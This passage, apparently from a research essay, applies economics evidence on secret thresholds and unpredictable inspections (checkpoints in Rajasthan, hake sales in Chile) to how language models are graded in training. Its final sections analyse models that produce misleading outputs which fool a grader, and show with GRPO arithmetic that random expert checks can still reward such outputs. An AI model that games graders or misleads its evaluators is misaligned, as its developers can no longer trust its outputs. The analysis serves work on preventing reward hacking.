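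The alternative is to toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task counts more. A worker who dislikes risk will then put effort into both as insurance. Suppose that only the task chosen by the coin pays, at w per unit of output, and that the harder task is h times as costly. If the worker does both tasks, the gap between his efforts is

ln(h) / (r w),

where r measures how much he dislikes risk. With h = 1.2 and w = 1, a worker with r = 1 puts 0.31 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. A more cautious worker with r = 4 chooses 0.23 and 0.19. If r is below about 0.4, the worker does only the easier task.

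The employer has to compensate the worker for the risk that hidden rules add. Open rules are better if the employer already knows which task is easier, if balance between the tasks isn't valuable enough, or if the worker doesn't mind risk. The last exception matters for machine learning because standard training objectives depend only on the average reward. Under these objectives, choosing between two criteria by coin toss is equivalent to giving half the reward for each. A developer who wants a model to satisfy both criteria has to reward the combination, for example by giving a reward only when the model passes both.

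### What if people guess the rule?

Keeping a threshold secret doesn't stop people from trying to meet it. If a hidden threshold lies between 0 and 10 and the evaluator makes no errors, a producer can find it to within 0.01 in ten submissions by halving the range each time. People with fewer chances to learn will guess wrong, which can hurt both them and the evaluator.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

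error rate when people must guess the rule − error rate when they know it.

Secrecy can make the evaluator less accurate. For example, on the 100-point scale, the evaluator sets the threshold at 52, expecting qualified people at 50 and 51 to raise their scores. If the threshold is secret and everyone believes it is 50, those people don't raise their scores, and the evaluator rejects them. People at 48 and 49 waste effort reaching 50 and are rejected too.

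Ghalme and colleagues used simulations to measure how much hiding the rule raised its error rate when each person learned it from a sample of other people's results. With artificial data, the increase was about 50 percentage points when the samples were tiny, and it levelled off at about 30 points once people had around 100 examples. By then, people's guesses about the rule were almost perfect, but they aimed exactly at the threshold they had inferred, so a small mistake could leave them just short. A producer who added a safety margin would fail less often.

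Another experiment used 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper. The loss from secrecy was about 9 points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and still about 4 points when they had 4,096. Applicants with few social connections would have fewer examples, so secrecy would hurt them most.

These comparisons use the same rule whether it is secret or public, and the evaluator designed that rule for people who know it. They don't compare the best secret rule with the best public one. Secrecy can also help. If the threshold is 50 but everyone believes it is 45, people at 48 and 49 see no need to raise their scores, and the evaluator correctly rejects them. If the threshold were public, both would raise their scores to 50 and be accepted. Ghalme and colleagues note that the price of opacity can be negative, but an evaluator can rely on this only if it knows what people believe.

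Hiding the rule can also lead to more mistakes while the evaluator is still learning which rule to use. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers people who know only past rules, such as applicants who look up last year's admission cutoffs. These people respond to a weighted average of the old rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In some cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or ten when γ = 0.9. An evaluator who already had a perfect rule could use it every time and make no mistakes, whether or not it was public.

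A language model's behavior reflects past rewards. When a developer changes a grader to close a loophole, the model may keep producing outputs that the old version accepted until it has received enough new rewards. Announcing the change in the prompt could shorten this delay, but only if the model has learned to use such information.

### Unpredictable inspections

The best evidence that unpredictability helps comes from law enforcement. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial of a campaign against drunk driving in Rajasthan, India. After a pilot in 2010, the main phase in 2011 covered 183 police stations. Some stations held their checkpoints at the best place for catching drunk drivers, others rotated at random among the three best places, and a control group had no campaign. Each station in the campaign held one to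 three checkpoints a week.

Rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 17% and nighttime deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The number of drunk drivers caught per night fell over time at the fixed checkpoints but held steady at the rotating ones, which suggests that drivers learned to avoid the fixed locations. The accident records don't show whether alcohol was involved, so the study can't link individual accidents to drunk driving.

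The value of unpredictability depended partly on what drivers believed. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that, given drivers' actual beliefs, the best campaign would have lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were checking every road. If drivers had known the police's strategy from the start, a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road would have been better.

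People can also learn from inspections how to evade them. Chile bans the sale of hake, a type of fish, every September while it reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomized how often inspectors visited markets and whether their schedule was predictable. Undercover shoppers then tried to buy hake. Predictable inspections became less effective over time, as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones because vendors who saw more inspections learned the system's weaknesses faster. Many of them took the fish off display but still sold it to customers who asked.

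In a trial of fisheries enforcement in Chile, infrequent and unpredictable inspections were the most cost-effective approach, according to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that supported the trial. Chile's fisheries agency later made its enforcement less predictable.

Neither trial randomized the standard. Drivers and vendors didn't know when or where an inspection would happen, but they knew what the law required. The results therefore support inspecting a random sample of work more directly than randomizing the pass mark. The Chilean result is also a warning for training, where the grader inspects every output and each reward gives the model information about what the grader misses.

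### Random checks in training

A developer could copy these inspections by sending a random 5% of a model's outputs to an expert. Suppose a misleading output always fools the ordinary grader and earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and the expert deducts 25 from each misleading output they examine. A misleading output then earns 1 − 0.05 × 25 = −0.25 on average, less than an honest failure, so by Lazear's reasoning the checks should work.

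With GRPO, random checks by an expert might not discourage misleading outputs. Suppose a group has four misleading attempts and four honest failures. There is an 81% chance that the expert examines none of the misleading attempts, and each of them then gets an advantage of +1. If the expert examines one, the large deduction for that attempt also increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides every reward. The caught attempt therefore gets an advantage of only −2.6, while the other three still get about +0.4 each. Averaged over all possibilities, a misleading attempt has an advantage of +0.75, so training makes misleading outputs more common.

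A bigger deduction barely changes this, because it increases the standard deviation by almost the same proportion. In a group like this one, the expert would have to examine about a quarter of the outputs to remove the advantage of misleading. The developer could instead use an algorithm that preserves the size of rare penalties, though a few very large penalties could make training less stable.

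None of the studies in this section trained a language model against a randomized threshold, so applying their results to training is an inference. A direct test would train three identical copies of a model, one with a fixed threshold, one with a randomized threshold that has the same average, and one with the graded reward that the randomized threshold produces on average. If training responds mainly to average rewards, the second and third copies should produce similar outputs, and fewer of them should lie just above the fixed threshold than in the first copy. A fourth copy, trained with a higher fixed threshold, would show whether randomizing does anything that a stricter standard can't.
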